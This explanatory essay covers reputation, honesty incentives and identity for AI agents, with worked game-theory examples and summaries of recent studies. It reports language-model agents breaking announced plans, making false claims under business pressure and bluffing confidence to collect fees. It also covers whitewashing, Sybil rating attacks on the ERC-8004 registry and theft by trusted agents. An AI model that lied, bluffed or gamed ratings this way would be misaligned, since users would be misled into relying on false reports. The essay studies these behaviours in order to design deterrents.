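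They prove that a very patient seller of either kind can earn nearly as much as it would if it could commit in advance to its best course of action. A buyer ignores a promise only if they think there is a substantial chance that an opportunist will break it. Each kept promise is then evidence of honesty, so buyers can stay sceptical for only a small share of sales.

The seller must usually know what it can deliver, or it will break promises it meant to keep. Each possible set of options must also sometimes be the only one the seller has, so that any promise could plausibly come from an honest seller. The result sets a minimum on what the seller can earn but does not guarantee that an opportunist always keeps its word.

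This result doesn't cover A's claim about 400 units because the claim states a fact rather than a promise. Fudenberg and colleagues chose to study promises partly because facts can be hard to verify afterwards. They also show that the result can fail when the buyer's payoff depends on something only the seller knows. In their example, buyers need high quality in some periods and low quality in others. They never buy, the seller delivers low quality whenever it can, and neither side learns anything about the other. B's profit likewise depends on stock that A can see and B cannot.

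More detailed records can weaken the incentive to stay honest. If buyers can see every past promise and action, an opportunist must keep its promises and also make the same ones that honest sellers make, and those may be unprofitable. Fudenberg and colleagues construct a case in which the opportunist earns 1.75 per period but would earn close to 2 if it could bind itself.

#### Language models that announce their plans

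In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep their word. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The agents then rated how much they trusted each other and saw those ratings before the next round.

When all five agents used the same model, how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62% of them in another. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10% and 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents' private plans had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time.

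In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% after that. GPT-5.2 continued to break at least 90%, although its agents' trust in each other stayed near the bottom of the scale. Llama also broke nearly all its announcements, but it announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. Llama would still score as badly as GPT-5.2 on a record of kept and broken promises.

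In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

### When one lie pays

Suppose A earns v per period while its record is good, but only w per period after B catches it lying. Let G be the gain from one lie and q the chance that B catches it. Let δ be the weight A puts on the next period, so a payoff of 1 is worth δ now if it arrives next period and δ² if it arrives the period after.

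If B catches the lie, A loses v − w in every later period. The total loss is

δ(v − w) + δ²(v − w) + … = δ(v − w)/(1 − δ).

A suffers this loss with probability q, so honesty pays if

G ≤ qδ(v − w)/(1 − δ).

If B misses the lie, A faces the same choice again next period, so if one lie is not worthwhile, neither is a series of lies.

With q = 0.5, δ = 0.9, v = 10 and w = 0, the right side is 45, so a lie worth 40 is not worth telling. If q falls to 0.4, the right side is 36 and the same lie pays. B would have to catch at least 44% of A's lies to deter it. Other changes also move the limit:

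| Change from the first example | Largest gain for which honesty still pays |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| B catches 40% of lies instead of 50% | 36 |
| The verdict arrives four periods later | 30 |
| A's weight on the next period is 0.8 | 20 |
| A can still earn 5 per period after being caught | 22.5 |
| One in ten honest claims is false, and B drops A after any false claim it detects | 28 |
| Ten equal customers share their verdicts and all drop A | 450 |

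The figure for late verdicts overstates how well B does, because A can tell more lies while it waits for a verdict. A also earns more after being caught if it can return under a new identity.

The case of honest errors shows a cost of being too strict. If B drops A after any false claim it detects, an honest sender also expects to lose its record eventually, so the record is worth less to it. With an honest error rate e, the condition becomes

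G ≤ q(1 − e)δ(v − w)/(1 − δ + δqe),

which gives 28 when e = 0.1. B can avoid this by judging A over many claims, but a single lie is then less likely to cost A anything.

A good record can also lower q. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including refunds and insurance claims. Each model first had to answer a neutral question to show that it knew what the company owed the customer. It then received a business reason to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie. The researchers designed the customer, another AI agent, to check the policy less readily the more it trusted the company's agent.

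Some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others made them in several fields. If B also relaxes its checks as it comes to trust A, a lie that would not have benefited A while it was building its record can benefit it once the record is good.

### Known end dates and unusually large orders

If A knows its contract with B is about to end, it has no future business to protect, so in the last period any lie with a positive gain is worth telling. With n periods left, the limit of 45 falls to 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so a lie that gains A 40 is worth telling once 20 or fewer periods remain.

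B can make the same calculation and stop relying on A for those 20 periods. But then A has no later business to lose, so it has a reason to lie just before they begin. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so B can't trust A even in the first one.

Trust can survive if B thinks that A may be honest by nature, because an opportunist then gains by imitating an honest sender. It can also survive if neither side knows when the dealings will end, so B should avoid telling A in advance which order will be the last. If A discounts the next period by 5% and there is also a 5% chance that the dealings stop, δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

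A single very large order causes the same problem even without an end date. Suppose a false claim earns A 0.1 for every unit B orders. A lie about 400 units earns 40, which is below the limit, but a lie about 1,000 units earns 100. A could be honest for years and still lie about the larger order.

B can cap its orders at 450 units per period, however good A's record is. B then has to split an order for 1,000 units into three smaller ones and wait for each verdict before placing the next. B could set a higher cap if A put up a deposit that it would forfeit for lying. To set any cap, B has to estimate A's commission, which A may prefer to hide.

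### The Confidence Game

The honesty condition assumes that B can recognise a lie. This is much harder when A states a probability, because even an accurate 0.85 is followed by a failure 15% of the time. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what a sender does in that situation.

In their model, a user faces a series of tasks and can either do each one herself or pay an AI agent to try. The agent can identify whether a task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. In their experiment, it succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. A completed task is worth 1 and the agent's fee is 0.10. The user always succeeds on her own, but the effort reduces her payoff by 0.50. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth p − 0.10, compared with 0.50 for doing the task herself, so she should delegate when p is above 0.60.

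The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. It may be honest, or it may be strategic and report whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user starts with beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability and updates both, but she sees how it performs only if she delegates. The mathematical results cover two rounds.

#### Why honest reporting is never an equilibrium

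If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck on an easy task and learn nothing about the agent's honesty. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust by failing. Arghal and colleagues prove that, for this reason, honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

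In the second round, a strategic agent claims high confidence whenever that would win it the fee. In the first round, it also considers the second fee. Let κ be the value it places on the first fee relative to the second. If the user would still trust it after a failure, the agent always bluffs, because bluffing doesn't put the second fee at risk. If a failure would end her trust, a bluff on a hard task gains the agent κ but has a 0.85 probability of losing it the second fee, which is worth 1. The agent then bluffs on every hard task if κ is above 0.85.

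Below that value, the agent bluffs on some hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to reading failures as bad luck. In the simpler of the two possible equilibria, the agent bluffs just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about delegating again. If κ is 1/3, she forgives about 61% of failures. A bluff is then worth 1/3 + 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.61, which is about 1. An honest low report is also worth 1, because it secures the next fee.

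In this equilibrium, the user forgives more failures when the agent is more patient, but the agent does not bluff less often. The agent bluffs more as its reputation improves, because a trusting user blames more failures on bad luck.

The honesty condition led to a more hopeful conclusion because it depended on B dropping A after catching a lie. The user in this game makes a new decision each round and has no reason to drop an agent she still believes is honest.

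#### Understating confidence to avoid a test

The user learns nothing about the agent from a task she does herself. An agent could therefore report low confidence on an easy task, giving up the fee to avoid the 15% risk of a damaging failure. If one failure would end her trust, this trade looks worthwhile when κ is below 0.15.

Strategic agents cannot keep hiding their easy tasks in equilibrium if the user delegates only after high reports. Agents that reported low on easy tasks would have even more reason to report low on hard ones, so only honest agents would send high reports. The user would then keep trusting an agent that failed after a high report, and strategic agents would have no reason to avoid a test. Arghal and colleagues prove that understatement survives in equilibrium only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. This requires her to believe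 that honest agents are a minority, and it requires strategic agents to also bluff by reporting high on some hard tasks.

B's threshold of 0.8 gives A a similar way to avoid a test, because B does not act on claims labelled 0.7.

#### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told the model its true chance of success, so any misreport came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. They collected about 4,000 reports across 100 situations, which differed in the user's beliefs and the weight on each round.

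The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had only a 15% chance of completing. It also claimed high confidence on 98.3% of the easy tasks, so it almost never understated its chances. The model bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts it always would.

The restraint seems to come from the model misjudging the user. In cases where she was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. It also overestimated how easily its reputation could be damaged. When its payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

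The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that it should maximise its payoff, and that its report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore measures how the model pursues fees under those instructions, and gives little evidence of what it would do without them. Bluffing rates also varied with the prompt's wording, from 62% to 86% across four other versions on the same grid.

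In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. It answered each question once normally and once inside the game. Its average confidence rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. Arghal and colleagues could not determine why accuracy fell.

The labels also became less informative. Average confidence had been 0.29 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but the gap was only 0.14 in the game, where more than half of the reports were exactly 1.0. Reinterpreting the labels would not recover the lost information.

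#### What bluffing costs the user

The table shows how this loss of information hurts the user. It applies the measured rates to 100 tasks in a single round and gives the total value to the user after fees and effort.

| Situation | Able agent, 80 easy tasks | Less able agent, 20 easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| User does everything herself | 50 | 50 |
| Honest agent | 70 | 55 |
| Bluffing agent, user believes every report | 64.6 | 34.8 |
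| Bluffing agent, user knows its ability and how often it bluffs | 64.6 | 50 |

If the user knows about the bluffs, she can stop delegating to the less able agent and avoid most of the loss. This knowledge does not help her with the able agent, because its high reports are right 76% of the time. She should still delegate after every high report, including the bluffs she cannot identify.

Arghal and colleagues made a fuller calculation that covers both rounds and the whole range of beliefs. In it, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains from delegation (the difference between having an honest agent and having none). About 71% of that loss comes from missing information, so a user who knew the reporting rates would still lose about 48% of the gains. If every agent were strategic, the trusting user would be better off with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents were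 able.

These figures depend partly on theory. The experiment measured only first-round reports, and the calculation assumes that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs.

#### From a human user to an AI receiver

Arghal and colleagues model the receiver as a human user, but their study had no human participants. They represent the user with a formula that updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the option that is best for her in the current round. The formula describes B's ordering software at least as well as it describes a person. Like the user, B chooses between relying on A and paying for another source, and A's commission works like the agent's fee. The incentive to bluff and the loss of information should therefore also arise between A and B. If B's language model decides without help from software, it may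 do worse than the formula, as the agents that followed malicious advice did.

The user never delegates just to learn, though Arghal and colleagues note that one who planned ahead would experiment. B, however, can check A's claims without placing orders by phoning the warehouse about a random sample, including claims labelled 0.7. A can then no longer avoid a test by understating its confidence.

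B's software can also commit to a rule in advance, such as dropping any sender whose high-confidence claims fail too often over 100 verdicts. An able agent that bluffed at the measured rate would be right on about 76 of 100 claims labelled 0.85. An honest agent would score that low only about 1% of the time, so B could drop the bluffer with little risk of dropping an honest agent that was merely unlucky.

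## Attaching a reputation to an identity that lasts

B can threaten to drop a sender that lies, but the threat is weak if the sender can come back under another name. In the earlier example, A earned 10 per period with a good record and nothing once B had caught it lying, so a lie had to be worth more than 45 to pay. Suppose A can instead return under a new name and earn w = 6 per period. The limit falls to

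0.5 × 0.9 × (10 − 6)/(1 − 0.9) = 18,

and a lie worth 40 now pays. This is *whitewashing*: dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agents without persistent identities, describes the same choice. An agent can take some of the value entrusted to it, but it then loses its reputation and has to pay to build a new identity. If a new identity is cheap enough, reputation alone may not keep the agent honest. Legal liability, exclusion or loss of access can raise the cost even when nobody has established who runs the agent.

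### Dues for newcomers

B can make whitewashing less attractive by treating every newcomer badly. The beta rule already does this to some extent, because a new sender starts at 1/2 and needs four true claims before B will order. If A makes one claim per period and earns nothing until B orders, it loses four periods of income by taking a new name. That loss deters only lies worth up to about 15. To deter a lie worth 40, B would have to make newcomers wait 21 periods. Honest newcomers would have to wait too, and would lose 89% of the value of their future business with B.

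Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that honest newcomers must face some disadvantage of this kind. In their model, members of a large population play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. A fraction α of the players leaves each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every identifier, but a new identifier is free, and nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has returned under a new identifier.

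If players had to keep their identifiers, they could cooperate with everyone from the first meeting and punish each cheat in the following period. When identifiers are free, cheats can escape that punishment by taking a new one. Players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

Friedman and Resnick's more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, who defect against them in a fraction x of periods. A veteran who cheats gains 1 but must return as a newcomer. In a period with dues, it then loses 2 if it meets a veteran, and 1 if it meets another newcomer it could otherwise have exploited. Since a share α of players are newcomers, and the cheat stays in the game with probability 1 − α, its expected loss is

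(1 − α) × x × (2 − α).

With α = 0.1, this outweighs the gain of 1 if x is at least 0.585. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. With α = 0.2, it drops to 0.89. Dues therefore reduce the average payoff more when participants come and go quickly, as AI agents may.

These dues are much lower than the 21 periods A would have to wait. Cheating in Friedman and Resnick's game gains only one period's payoff and everyone sees it, whereas A's lie gains four periods of income and B catches only half of all lies.

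Their proof that nothing does much better assumes a large population in which players occasionally make mistakes. Someone then makes a mistake in almost every period, so one more defection hardly affects how the group treats newcomers. To deter cheating, players must therefore expect to earn more as veterans than as newcomers, by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. The most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans, because this lowers newcomers' earnings and raises veterans' earnings. A trial period at low stakes is less efficient. B's waiting period is inefficient in the same way, so B might do better to ask newcomers for a few free reports.

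#### Entry fees and single-issue pseudonyms

The dues can also be charged as an explicit entry fee. If A has to pay F whenever it takes a new name, the limit rises from 18 to 18 + 0.45F, so a fee of about 49 would deter the lie worth 40. An honest newcomer that expects to earn 6 per period would still enter, because its future earnings are worth 60, but one that expects only 4 per period would stay out.

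Friedman and Resnick make the same point about wealth. In their example, α is 0.1 and a unit of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. The fee would have to be at least 111 to deter the wealthy, but a player can expect to gain at most 10 from the game, so the poor would stay away. Sharing the fees among the players would return the money, but it would encourage some to stay only for the payments, and those who left early would still lose out.

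Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym for each arena, such as a marketplace. Blind signing lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other players distrust anyone without a certificate, so a person with a bad record gains little by starting again under a new pseudonym. In theory, this restores full cooperation without revealing anyone's name.

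A person could still borrow other people's identities to get more certificates. In a larger arena, a bad record affects more of its owner's activities, but observers can also link more of those activities to each other. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to certify principals, because one principal can run any number of copies of the same software.

### Sybil identities

*Sybil identities* are many identities that one party secretly controls. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) lists gaining influence and evading punishment as reasons to create them.

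Suppose A has eight true claims and two false ones, for a beta estimate of 0.75. If ten fake customers each report one true claim, the estimate rises to 19/22, or 0.86, and B starts ordering from A. A can also attack a rival that has 45 true claims and five false ones. Fifteen fake complaints would lower the rival's estimate from 0.88 to 0.69, and B would stop ordering from it.

Spare identities also defeat a waiting period. A can register twenty names at once and have each make small, true claims until B accepts it. When B drops one name, A continues under another and loses almost nothing. A fee works better because A has to pay it for every name.

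*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation formula can be both symmetric and Sybil-proof. A symmetric formula depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who gave them. Suppose agent A creates a fake copy of every agent and has the copies rate each other exactly as the originals do. The formula must give each copy the same score as its original, so A now controls an identity with the top score.

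B can avoid this by giving up symmetry, as EigenTrust does when it starts from a few agents chosen beforehand. B can also ignore reports from advisers it has never tested. But B then gets no help from honest new customers, and A's fake customers can earn B's trust by first giving accurate reports about other senders.

### ERC-8004, an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating made on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May 2026.

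The standard has three registries. The identity registry identifies each agent by a numbered, transferable token, which can link to a file describing the agent and its services. The reputation registry stores ratings, each made up of a number and two free-text labels. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found none in operation on these blockchains.

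Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this restriction by rating the agent from another wallet (the account a user signs blockchain transactions from). The specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybils, which are fake identities controlled by one party. It leaves filtering to outside services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate the reviewers did not yet exist.

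| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
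| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description file. The share that worked may be lower than the table suggests, because an agent can declare a service that does not respond.

#### How cheaply a score can move

The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and ratings can be almost any number, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one. To raise an average from m to a target t, an attacker needs

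n(t − m)/(100 − t)

ratings of 100, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 could reach 90 with two more. In the data, the median agent needed only one.

The ratings also had little connection to real dealings. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% cited neither a payment nor a task. The ratings didn't all measure the same thing, either. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

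#### Finding the Sybils

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source, directly or through other wallets, and flagged them as Sybils. In a separate case on Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents.

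Shared funding does not prove that reviewers are under common control. A company might fund wallets for its customers, and the test could then flag independent reviewers. It could also miss an operator who funds each wallet from a different source. The largest groups behave so repetitively that they are very likely automated, but the exact percentages are less certain.

Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so their purpose is unclear. Little money was at stake. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, although that was about 259 times the cost of a rating. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

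Their results are strong evidence that a registry fails as a guide to reliability if names and ratings cost almost nothing and raters need not show that they dealt with the agent. They recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task, using a median or trimmed average, and limiting the combined influence of wallets with the same funder. Nobody has tested these changes against attackers who adapt to them.

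The study does not show that closed registries fail in the same way. A marketplace could admit only companies whose identity it has checked and accept ratings only from paying customers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws a similar contrast between conventional and blockchain finance. In conventional finance, someone must open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable before a software agent can trade. On a blockchain, software can trade from a wallet without any of this. The marketplace's checks would make whitewashing and Sybil attacks harder, but they would also exclude some honest newcomers and give the operator a great deal of power.

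### The dissociative-identity argument

The owner of an ERC-8004 token can sell it together with its ratings, so even a lasting name may pass to someone else. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue more broadly that a language-model agent cannot support a reputation even if nobody sells or changes its name, because nothing behind the name has to stay the same. They compare this to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states, and to the difficulty courts have had assigning responsibility in such cases.

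Their argument has six steps:

1. Reputation depends on eight conditions: a persistent identity, consistent behaviour, repeated dealings, memory, observable conduct, sensitivity to punishment, new identities that are costly to create, and onlookers who learn from what happens to others.
2. An agent has no fixed boundary. Its developer can replace the model, prompt, tools or memory separately while keeping the name.
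3. An agent has no stable character. A prompt can give it a new persona, and its behaviour can drift during ordinary conversation.
4. An agent has no lasting memory of its own. Its model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, and its operator can erase or edit any external memory, so punishment does not change it.
5. An agent is not unique. Its operator can copy it, delete it and start an identical one within seconds.
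6. A record under the agent's name therefore does not show what the agent is, predict what it will do or give it a reason to improve. Governments and companies should constrain and monitor agents instead of rating them.

The second step harms B most. Suppose 57 of A's 60 claims have come true when A's developer switches to a cheaper model that is right only 70% of the time. If B forgets nothing, its estimate of A's reliability stays above 0.8 for about 84 more claims, and B loses an average of $100 per order, or $8,400 in all. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, B would stop ordering after about five orders.

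*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) lists features of language models that can weaken an agent's identity, including statelessness, randomness and sensitivity to prompts. B can tolerate a little drift in A's character, because it only needs A's claims about stock to be true at a fairly steady rate. A record can establish that rate, provided A does not behave differently when the stakes are higher.

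The point about punishment is weaker, because B's threat targets A's principal, who collects the commission, loses it when B stops ordering, and can replace a model that lies. None of this requires A to remember or regret anything. Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's agents with identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer, with people taking the blame for decisions they barely controlled, and to fail completely for agents that have no principal. B could refuse to rely on agents without a principal, but that would not solve the problem of long chains.

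Hu and colleagues also overstate what Friedman and Resnick found about copies and new names. They write at one point that cooperation "collapses" when pseudonyms are free, but Friedman and Resnick show that dues can preserve most of it. The proof about Sybils rules out only symmetric formulas. A copy of a trusted agent under a new name would also start at 1/2 under B's rule, so it would gain nothing from the original's record unless B assumed the two were equally reliable.

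In the experiments described earlier, reputation made language-model agents more cooperative. Hu and colleagues reply that such experiments supply the missing conditions, because RepuNet's agents had persistent identities and stable configurations, and nobody tried to manipulate them. This objection fairly limits what the results show, but it also suggests that reputation can work among language-model agents if something else keeps their identities fixed.

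Monitoring would not fully replace B's record either, because it could show which software and tools A used but not whether the supplier has 400 units.

### What the record should attach to

A record attached to A's principal survives any change to A's software. The threat of lost business also stays with the party that can respond to it. But one principal may run both a careful agent and a careless one, and a combined record would be wrong for both. The principal could also set up a new company to escape a bad record, although this usually takes more time and money than creating a wallet.

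Linking agents to their principals also reduces the principals' privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines a person whose agent looks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If different services could link the agent's requests to each other and to her, they could learn all of this. Friedman and Resnick's single-issue pseudonym would help, since B could keep a lasting record without knowing whose it was.

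B could instead attach the record to an exact configuration, identified by a hash of A's model, prompt, tools and memory. Because that configuration does not change, the record would be a better guide to the next claim. But many agents add to their memory after every task, which would give them a new hash each time. If B left memory out of the hash, two agents with the same hash could behave differently. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and leave it open. A hash also cannot prove which configuration is running, but they cite work on zero-knowledge proofs that could do so without revealing the developer's secrets.

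A fixed configuration is also easy to abandon. If B attached the record only to the configuration, A's principal could change a word in A's prompt after A lied and start again with a clean record.

Hu and colleagues propose re-evaluating an agent and resetting its reputation whenever its configuration changes. This would stop a new model from inheriting a good record it had not earned. But the reset would also clear a bad record, so it could make whitewashing easier. Honest developers would have to earn their reputation again after every improvement, which might discourage them from fixing faults.

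A combination would work better. B can keep one record for the principal and another for each configuration, and start each new configuration at the principal's overall success rate, with the weight of, say, ten claims. If the principal's claims have been true 95% of the time, B can order at once. If the new model is right only 70% of the time, B stops after about 15 orders instead of 84. If the principal's claims have been true only 60% of the time, every new configuration starts at 60%, so A gains nothing by changing the prompt. B still needs A to announce its changes truthfully, or some way to detect them.

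*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* concludes that existing research has not fully solved the problem of verifiably connecting a user, the code that runs and the party responsible for it.

### Naming and identity standards

Current standards mostly establish who controls an agent's name or key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It treats an agent as a *workload*, meaning a running piece of software, and gives it exactly one identifier. A credential binds that identifier to a cryptographic key, so the agent can prove that the identifier is its own.

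Credentials should expire quickly, and the language model must never have access to them, since a malicious message could make it reveal them. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the issuer can check the agent's software, configuration and hardware. Kasselman and colleagues' draft does not require any particular check, so an agent could keep its identifier after its developer replaced the model. An IETF working group has since adopted the work, and a new document replaced the draft in September 2026.

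The identifier is unique only within a *trust domain*, roughly the systems that get their identifiers from one authority. If A's company runs that authority, it can give A a new identifier after every lie. B should therefore attach the lasting part of its record of A to the trust domain, which is part of the identifier in the widely used SPIFFE format.

Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes another open specification, still in draft, that connects an agent to an internet domain name, a certificate and a public log. An example name is "v1.0.0.payments.example.com". B could check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the other agent holds the right key. These checks don't cover the agent's model or prompt. The version number would let B keep separate records for different versions, but only if the operator changed the number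 whenever it changed the agent. A new domain name is cheap, so the name alone would do little to prevent whitewashing.

| Identifier | What it binds the agent to | What could change without changing the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | A token in a blockchain wallet | The software and the owner |
| IETF draft | A key and a workload within one trust domain | Anything the issuer does not check |
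| Agent Name Service | A domain name, certificate and log entry | The software, if the operator keeps the same version number |
| Single-issue pseudonym | One person or company in one arena | All the software that party runs |
| Configuration hash | An exact model, prompt, set of tools and memory | The principal |

Flanagan reports that an IETF meeting in November discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The answer depends on what the identifier is for. B can combine results from every copy with the same configuration to predict whether A's next claim is true, but may need to know which copy sent a false claim to investigate it.

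Flanagan also asks what a service needs to know about a subagent, which an agent creates to do part of a task. If A's subagent checks the stock and reports directly to B under its own identifier, B has no record for it. B can treat it as an unknown sender, or count its claims in the record of A's principal. The second option prevents the principal from lying through disposable subagents, but requires proof that the subagent acts for that principal.

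## Sanctions beyond the loss of reputation

If A can return under a new name and earn 6 per period instead of 10, the threat of a bad record deters only lies worth up to 18. B can raise that limit by asking A for a *stake*, or deposit. *Slashing* means taking some or all of the stake when a claim proves false, and A cannot get that money back by changing its name.

### How large the stake has to be

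With a stake S, a caught lie costs A both its record and its deposit, so honesty pays if

G ≤ q(δ(v − w)/(1 − δ) + S).

As before, B catches half of A's lies (q = 0.5) and A's weight on the next period is δ = 0.9. With v = 10 and w = 6, the record is worth 0.9 × 4/0.1 = 36 to A. A lie that gains 40 has no expected net benefit for A if 40 ≤ 0.5 × (36 + S), so the stake S must be at least 44. If A had no reputation to lose, it would have to deposit 80.

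The stake B needs grows by 0.2 with each extra unit it orders, because a false claim earns A 0.1 per unit. An order for 1,000 units requires a stake of 164. If A deposits only 44, B should order no more than 400 units at a time. B should also check that the deposit covers B alone. If ten customers share one stake, A can lie to all of them in the same period and forfeit the money only once.

### The cost of penalising honest senders

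The example so far assumes that B never penalises an honest sender. Suppose B does so by mistake in 5% of periods. Lying then raises A's chance of a penalty by only 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so if v and w stay the same, the stake must rise to about 53. An honest sender loses 5% of that on average, or about 2.6 per period, which is more than a quarter of its income.

| Honest periods that end in a penalty | Stake needed | Average forfeit per honest period |
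|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 0 |
| 5% | 53 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 64 | 6.4 |
| 15% | 78 | 11.7 |

In the last row, an honest sender forfeits more than the 10 it earns, so it would do better to leave. Each mistaken penalty also damages the sender's record, and the last column does not include that damage.

B can easily end up in the 5% row. A perfectly calibrated sender that makes one claim per period at 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time. If B notices half of those errors and slashes the stake each time, it penalises the sender in 5% of periods.

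B could instead take part of the stake according to the Brier score. If B charges 50 times the score, A loses 40.5 for a false claim labeled 0.9 but only 18 for one labeled 0.6, and a true claim labeled 0.9 costs it 0.5. A minimizes its average charge by stating the probability it believes. A sender whose claims labeled 0.9 are true 90% of the time would still pay an average of 4.5 per claim, but B could return that amount as a fixed fee.

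### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

The calculation above treats A's gain from lying as fixed, but customers give more business to a sender they trust. *Tempting the Agent* includes this effect in its model of an agent that handles other people's money. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's record. The *reputation level* measures how well customers rate the agent, and *maturity* measures how much recent evidence supports that rating. Business grows with both, and a high rating attracts more business when a long record supports it.

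In each period, the agent chooses between honest work and a one-shot deviation. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings. If it deviates, it takes a large share of the money entrusted to it, loses its record, and pays to start again.

A better reputation therefore increases both the fees the agent stands to lose and the amount it can take. In the simplest case, records change so slowly that the agent's business stays constant. Each unit of business then earns an honest agent f/(1 − δ) in fees over time, where f is the fee per period, while a dishonest agent takes a share θ once. The paper's baseline values are f = 0.06 and θ = 0.7. With δ = 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6 and the theft 0.7, so each additional unit of business makes theft more attractive. With δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2, so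 a better reputation strengthens the incentive to stay honest.

A stake changes both sides of the comparison. The agent forfeits it after a theft, but while it works honestly, it cannot use the money for anything else. Suppose the stake is 10% of the business and locking it up costs 3% of its value per period. With δ = 0.9 and the paper's baseline costs of starting again, its formulas give these values:

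| Business entrusted (maximum = 1) | Honest work, no stake | Theft, no stake | Honest work, 10% stake | Theft, 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a stake, the agent is honest while its business is small but steals once that business exceeds about 45% of the maximum. With the 10% stake, honest work is more profitable than stealing at every size.

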